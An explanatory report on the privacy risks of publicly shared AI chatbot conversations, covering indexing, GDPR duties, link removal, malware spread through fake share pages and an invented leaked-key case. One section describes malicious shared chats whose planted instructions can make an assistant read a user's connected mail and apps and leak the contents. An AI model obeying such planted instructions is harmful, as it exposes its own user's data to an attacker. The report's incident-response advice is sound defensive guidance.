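More than 10,000 people signed the Mozilla Foundation's petition, *Meta* (2025), which called for clearer signs that a post would be public, a familiar share menu, and notices to users who had already posted. According to the foundation, Meta contacted it and "briefly" added a warning screen that users couldn't skip. CPO Magazine's *Meta AI Adds Warning That All Prompts, Including Those With Personal Information* reports that the feed then mostly showed posts from official Meta accounts. The article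 doesn't establish whether the warning deterred ordinary users or Meta stopped displaying their posts. The app had a setting that kept all of a user's conversations from going public, but someone who misunderstood the Share button had little reason to look for it.

In September 2025 Meta replaced Discover with Vibes, a feed of short AI-generated videos (Particle.news, *Meta Debuts Vibes, an AI-Only Short-Video Feed Inside the Meta AI App*). Hart, a reporter for The Verge, later found that the public conversations had disappeared from the app. Some public posting remains, however. On its current help page, Meta explains how to remove posts from a feed on its website and warns that deleting all your chats doesn't delete public posts or videos.

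Vibes probably reduces accidental disclosure even if its buttons are no clearer, because people making a video for a feed, unlike people asking a chatbot about a rash, expect others to see it.

### Who is responsible for an exposed chat

In July 2026, Anthropic told Nolan that people who share a conversation "are making that content publicly accessible". xAI tells Grok users in its FAQ that they control what they share, where and for how long.

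This defence has some merit. The chats were private until somebody pressed a button, and a company can't supervise what recipients do with a link. OpenAI had no part in Ana's brother posting her chat in the forum without asking her. Many people also want open links, and a service that treated every user as confused would be tiresome to use.

Critics reply that the button's name suggests something narrower. Nolan points out that people typically use it to send a conversation to one other person, and Fortune (2025) adds that they even use it to send conversations to their own email address. Sharing a document or a photo album often begins with choosing who will get it. In its petition, the Mozilla Foundation objected to "consent buried in unclear buttons" and asked for an explanation at the moment of sharing and wherever the shared content appeared.

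The defence is weakest where the company enlarged the audience. In its May 2025 FAQ, xAI warned that a search engine might list a Grok link if the user posted it publicly, for example on social media. By August xAI was publishing the links on Grok's website, so a user who relied on that warning and sent a link to only one friend would have wrongly thought the chat was safe.

It seems fairer to hold each party responsible for the exposure it could have prevented. The author controls what goes into the chat and who gets the link first, and a recipient controls whether to post it. Only the company can set noindex, add an expiry date or offer a list of named readers, so it should be responsible for those settings. This applies even when the user shared the chat willingly, because consenting to one reader doesn't mean consenting to every later audience.

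In its help article on public links, Anthropic now answers yes to the question "I only sent the link to one person. Is it still public?" Including the question suggests that the company expects people to assume such a link is private.

### Article 25(2) of the GDPR

Under Article 25(2) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), organisations that decide how and why to process personal data must, by default, process only the data needed for each purpose. The duty covers how much they collect, how long they store it and who can access it. In particular, they must ensure that personal data does not become accessible "to an indefinite number of natural persons" without the individual's intervention.

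An open link arguably fits that phrase, because nothing limits how many people can use it. A company could respond that almost nobody can find a long random address, so few people will use the link until someone posts it, though that argument would have been hard to make for Grok in August 2025.

It is harder to decide what counts as intervention. A company can argue that pressing Share counts, since the chat was private until then. But someone who presses Share to send a chat to her brother has intervened to give one person access, and a regulator could reasonably require a separate choice before the page opens to everyone. On that reading, Claude's current default more clearly complies than ChatGPT's. The rule on storage periods also gives some support to expiry dates, since a chat that Ana shared for one afternoon doesn't need to stay online for years.

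Ana's chat also includes her landlord's name and conduct, which are his personal data, and he did nothing to share them. If "the individual" means the person the data describes, Ana's click can't substitute for his. Applied strictly, this reading would rule out most open links to conversations about other people, along with much ordinary sharing elsewhere on the internet, so a regulator might hesitate to go that far.

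It is unclear whether any regulator has applied Article 25(2) to shared AI chats. Nolan's account of the July 2026 episode mentions no such decision, but that is weak evidence, because data protection authorities can investigate for years before they publish anything. Ireland's Data Protection Commission has applied the article to social media, fining Meta €405 million over Instagram in 2022 and TikTok €345 million in 2023, in both cases partly because children's accounts were public by default. A chat, by contrast, stays private until its author presses Share, so a regulator would first have to decide how large an audience that click permits.

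## Responding to an exposed or malicious link

Ana learns that her AI conversation about her lease has spread when her landlord emails her a sentence from it. She can take down the shared page herself in under a minute, but removing copies of the conversation takes longer and depends on other people.

### When a chat has become public

Ana should begin by saving the link's address, which she will need for later requests. Then she should work in this order:

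1. Disable the shared link.
2. Replace any password or key that appears in the chat.
3. Ask search engines to drop the result.
4. Ask archives and dataset holders to delete their copies.

Disabling the link takes seconds and stops new readers, but it doesn't remove copies that people have already saved. If the conversation included a password, changing it makes every copy of the old one useless, which no deletion request can do. People can't replace a diagnosis or details of their debts in the same way.

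ChatGPT lists a user's shared links under "Data controls" in its settings. If a recipient replied to a shared chat, the copy this created stays in the recipient's history, and only the recipient can delete it. Claude users can view their shared chats on a phone but need a browser to delete them, according to Privacy International's settings guide, *Claude*.

Deleting the chat is less reliable than deleting the link. The two are separate records, so deleting the chat disables the link only if the company's software removes both. In August 2025, Search Engine Journal warned that deleting a ChatGPT conversation left its public link in place. *Your Shared ChatGPT Chats May Be Publicly Searchable* (Constantinescu, 2025) gave the same warning and kept it after an update in April 2026. OpenAI now says that deleting a chat also disables its shared link. However, if the chat has a scheduled task,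 deleting the chat pauses the task but leaves the task's own shared link working.

OpenAI may have changed how deletion works, or the warnings may have been wrong. Either way, Ana can delete the link itself and then open its address in a private browser window to check that it no longer works.

Other companies' rules for shared links vary. Microsoft disables a Copilot link when the user deletes the conversation, and Google disables a Gemini link if the user deletes any part of the chat. xAI and Perplexity explain how to withdraw a link but not what happens to it when the user deletes only the chat. Meta says users have to remove public Meta AI posts separately.

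| Assistant | Where to end sharing | Does deleting the chat end it? | What a reader who continued the chat has |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Settings, Data controls, Shared links | Yes, but not a linked task's link | A copy that stays |
| Claude | Share menu, or Settings, Privacy, Shared chats | Yes for email invitations; not documented for public links | Nothing; readers can't continue |
| Gemini | Settings, Your public links | Yes | A copy that stays, if the reader's activity history is on |
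| Copilot | Settings, Data controls, Shared links | Yes | A separate copy |
| Perplexity | Share button, then "Private" | Not documented | A separate thread |
| Grok (May 2025) | The share-links page on Grok's website | Not documented | Not documented |
| Meta AI, public posts | The post's menu, then "Remove from Feed" | No | Not documented |

### Search results and saved copies

A dead page can remain in search results until the search engine visits it again. Google's Refresh Outdated Content tool speeds up its removal and is meant for people who don't own the website, like Ana. She needs a Google account and the page's exact address, including capital letters. Processing can take a few days.

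She has to disable the link first, because Google refuses the request if the page is still accessible, according to Google's *Denials for refresh outdated content or SafeSearch label requests*. If she only replaced the snapshot with a cleaned-up version, Google could remove the old description but keep listing the page.

The tool affects only Google's results, so Ana has to contact other search engines separately. Her brother should also delete his forum post, which still describes the chat.

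Internet Archive's *How do I request to remove something from archive.org?* asks people who want archived copies removed for the address, the period to exclude and the period during which they controlled the site or account. The Archive reviews each request but doesn't promise to grant it. Under its *Wayback Machine Exclusion Request* form, a person who holds the user account that directly posted a page counts as controlling it. Ana seems to qualify, but a ChatGPT share page normally doesn't show her name, and the form asks people not to send screenshots as proof. Her ChatGPT data export might help because it lists shared-link IDs, though she shouldn't leave the shared page public while she waits for the export.

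Her landlord is in a weaker position because, according to the form, a mention of someone's name is typically not enough to exclude a page. He may be unable to remove a chat that describes him at length.

Dataset holders come last because they are the hardest to find. The maintainers of *sharetrawl* remove chats on request. In the EU, the right to erasure gives Ana's request some legal weight, with exceptions for research. Neither helps with copies that other people have already downloaded.

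### After running a command or installing a program

Now suppose Ana's brother did paste the command from the false "Apple Support" page into his Mac. Official advice for him is in ASD's ACSC's *I’m a victim of a malware attack. What should I do?* (2023), a guide from Australia's national cyber agency. Adapted to an infostealer, its steps are:

1. Turn off Wi-Fi and Bluetooth on the infected computer and unplug external drives.
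2. On a different, clean device, change passwords, starting with email and banking, and turn on multi-factor login.
3. Run a full antivirus scan on the infected computer.
4. Wipe the computer and reinstall its operating system.
5. Report the attack and watch for unfamiliar logins and payments.

The guide recommends changing passwords after the scan and wiping the computer only if it still shows signs of malware. With an infostealer, it is better to change passwords immediately, because a full scan can take a long time and the thief already has them. Waiting for signs of malware is also risky. ASD's ACSC warns in its advice on infostealers that many of them remove themselves after stealing data, so a computer that seems healthy may still have been infected. Some attackers also leave a backdoor, as those behind the false Atlas guide did, and wiping the computer is the more reliable way to remove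 it.

A new password may not keep the thief out, because a stolen browser cookie can stay valid for days and bypass even multi-factor login, according to *The silent heist* (ASD's ACSC, 2026). So Ana's brother should also sign out of all devices on each service. If he has cryptocurrency, he should move it to a new wallet, because he can't change the recovery phrase of the old one.

Wiping the computer deletes his files, and any backup drive he has connected since the infection may carry the malware. If he has no safe backup, the Australian guide suggests professional help. *Secure your devices*, from the New Zealand government's Own Your Online, describes a cheaper method in which he stays offline and copies only important files, such as photos, to a clean USB stick, leaving out apps and being selective about downloads.

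If he uses the Mac for work, he should tell his employer the same day. *The silent heist* describes a case, based on several real ones, in which an employee installed a fake copy of a note-taking program on her own laptop. Her browser had saved her work password. A criminal bought the password, entered her employer's network, stole sensitive data and then encrypted the company's files.

Someone who saw such instructions but didn't follow them only needs to close the page, according to Own Your Online's *Social engineering scam ClickFix using websites to spread malware* (2026).

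### After replying to a suspicious chat

Replying to a shared chat doesn't in itself install anything on the reader's computer, so there is normally no reason to wipe it. The danger is in what the assistant can read and do. If Ana's brother becomes suspicious of the deposit chat, he should:

1. Stop any response in progress and send nothing more in that chat.
2. Disconnect the apps that the assistant can use.
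3. Check saved memories, scheduled tasks and plugins for anything he didn't add.
4. Report the original link, then delete his copy of the chat.

A user who has sent a message in a malicious shared chat should disconnect their apps before investigating, because their next message could trigger the planted instruction again. They can then look for activity labels such as "Talked to Gmail" and check their sent mail. If the assistant read their email, they should assume that the attacker has seen it and change any password it contained. Even if there is no label, the attacker may have obtained what they typed or uploaded in the chat.

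If he doesn't recognise a memory, he loses little by deleting it, even if it looks harmless.

Anyone who plans to report a shared conversation should save the link before deleting their copy, because they need it for the report. ChatGPT share pages may have a "Report conversation" button, and OpenAI says in its FAQ that people can report a page without signing in. Gemini's share pages have a report button below the headline.

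### What an organisation can control

Employers can find only some of the links their staff have made. Anthropic says administrators on Claude's Enterprise plan can export audit logs that include sharing activity. OpenAI's compliance tool for Enterprise customers covers scheduled tasks but not their shared links, and Business workspaces have no data export. An employer may therefore have to ask employees to check their own lists of shared links.

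None of these records include links made in personal accounts. Such links are also the obvious workaround for an employee who wants to show a chat to a client when workspace links open only for colleagues. A ban on outside sharing is more likely to work if the employer also offers an approved way to do it, such as Claude's email invitations. Google (2026) announced in March that Gemini administrators can allow public links for a single department or group. In Copilot, sensitivity labels on confidential material can prevent people from sharing a conversation.

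Turning sharing off in a ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu workspace also stops members from scheduling tasks from shared links, so it protects people who open links as well as those who share them. An organisation responding to a leak still needs to find and delete old links, because on some services they keep working after an administrator turns sharing off.

To protect against pasted commands, ASD's ACSC (2026) recommends allowing only approved programs to run, limiting what scripts can launch, and stopping web pages from writing to the clipboard. It also suggests preventing PowerShell, a Windows program for typed commands, from connecting to the internet without the organisation's approval. The advisory concerns hacked websites that infected Windows computers, and its PowerShell rules would not have stopped the Terminal commands on the fake Claude pages. Blocking clipboard access would also break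 the copy buttons on legitimate pages, and readers could still select and copy a malicious command by hand.

Lists of approved programs can also let attacks through. The July attackers used a genuine program signed by JetBrains, which a rule that trusts JetBrains's signature might have allowed. A stricter rule would also cover the library files that a program loads, but it takes more work to maintain.

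Swiss NCSC's *Week 8* (2026) relies partly on teaching staff that no legitimate website would ask them to enter system commands by hand. The rule works well against fake human-verification tests but is too broad for programmers, who regularly install software by copying commands from the developer's website and will soon learn to ignore it. An employer could set stricter limits for staff who never need a command line and give programmers separate machines or accounts for such work.

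### The cost of blocking share pages

An employer that wants to keep the assistant available can try to block only its share pages. This requires a tool that can see full web addresses, such as a managed browser.

Even then, a rule to block these links is hard to write. *Malware campaign abusing ChatGPT shared links detected* (2026), an alert from Azerbaijan's government computer-emergency team, reports that the false outage notice was at an address with "s" after the domain, where a shared conversation has "share". A rule that blocked only "share" would have missed it. OpenAI also uses the "s" form for scheduled tasks, so blocking both forms would stop colleagues from sharing those tasks. It would also stop staff from opening chats that clients or contractors send them.

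Blocking advertisements would disrupt less work than blocking share pages. Huntress recommends ad blockers to individuals, and most victims in the published campaigns arrived through a sponsored result. An employer could block advertisements for everyone, show a warning before share pages, and block those pages completely only for staff who handle especially sensitive data. This would not stop malicious links sent by email.

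### What the service should do

A company that hosts shared pages needs a reporting button that works without an account, since many victims arrive from a search engine. It also needs to act on reports quickly, because even a short-lived page can attract a lot of attention, as Huntress notes. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to accept reports of illegal content electronically and handle them in a timely way, but it sets no general deadline in hours.

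Removing one page achieves little if the same account has made 20 others. The company should look for similar pages and report the outside download site to its host, since the site can keep infecting people, as it did after the July campaign.

The company can often alert users to problems they couldn't discover themselves. It could warn signed-in users who opened a shared page before it turned out to be malicious. It could also use search engines' tools for website owners to find which shared chats appear in search results, then tell each person who shared one which link appeared and how to disable it. It is unclear whether OpenAI, xAI or Anthropic notified these users individually. A public statement reaches only people who follow the news, and many of them will have forgotten what they shared.

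### When exposure counts as a data breach

The GDPR defines a personal data breach as a breach of security, whether accidental or deliberate, that leads to the loss, destruction, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to it.

Article 33 of the GDPR requires the organisation responsible for the data to notify its regulator without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach. It doesn't have to notify the regulator if the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk, but it must record every breach. It can send a partial report on time and add details later. If the risk to people is high, Article 34 generally requires the organisation to tell them as well. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a 96-hour deadline that would apply only to high-risk breaches, so organisations should check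 which rule is in force.

Malware that steals a company's customer records clearly causes a breach, and an employee who puts those records behind an open link without permission usually does too.

Chats in search results are harder to classify. A company can argue that its security worked as designed because the author created an open link. That argument is strong when a ChatGPT user knowingly ticked the box for search listing, but weaker when the company meant to keep pages out of search and used the wrong setting, as with Bard. A regulator could treat such a mistake as a security breach, which would start the 72-hour reporting deadline, or as a badly chosen default under Article 25(2), which would not. It is unclear whether any regulator has decided this question for shared AI chats.

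### A leaked API key, hour by hour

In this invented case, Lena writes software for an online bookshop in France. Her API key, a secret string that lets a program use an online service, gives access to the shop's customer database.

- **Monday, 10:00.** Lena asks ChatGPT to fix some code and shares the chat with a contractor from her personal account. The code contains the key.
- **Monday, 14:00.** The contractor posts the link on a programming forum.
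- **Tuesday, 02:10.** Someone copies the key and downloads 1,800 customer records.
- **Tuesday, 09:00.** A stranger emails Lena to say that the key is public. By 09:03 she has saved the link's address and deleted the link.
- **Tuesday, 09:20.** She has created a new key, put it into the shop's software and cancelled the old one.
- **Tuesday, 11:00.** The database's access logs show the download.

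The old key worked for 23 hours and 20 minutes after Lena shared the chat. If she had only deleted the link, the thief could still use the key. Creating a new key would not have been enough either, because many services keep the old one working until someone cancels it. Aident's *Claude Shared Chats on Google?* advises people who have exposed a key to replace it, review the access logs and treat the event as a possible disclosure.

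The shop could argue that it became aware of the breach at 11:00, when it found confirmation in the logs. Counting from the stranger's email is safer and gives a deadline of 09:00 on Friday. The shop sends its regulator a first report on Wednesday, before it knows who took the records.

If complete logs had shown that nobody used the key, the shop could probably have recorded the incident without notifying the regulator. It could not have assumed this if logs had been missing, because it would have had no evidence that the records were safe.

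The records contain names, home addresses and orders. A list of books can reveal an illness, a religion or a plan to leave a spouse, so the shop judges the risk high and writes to all 1,800 customers on Wednesday afternoon. Lena has asked Google to remove the search result and the Internet Archive to exclude its copy. By Friday the Archive has not replied, but the key in its copy no longer works.
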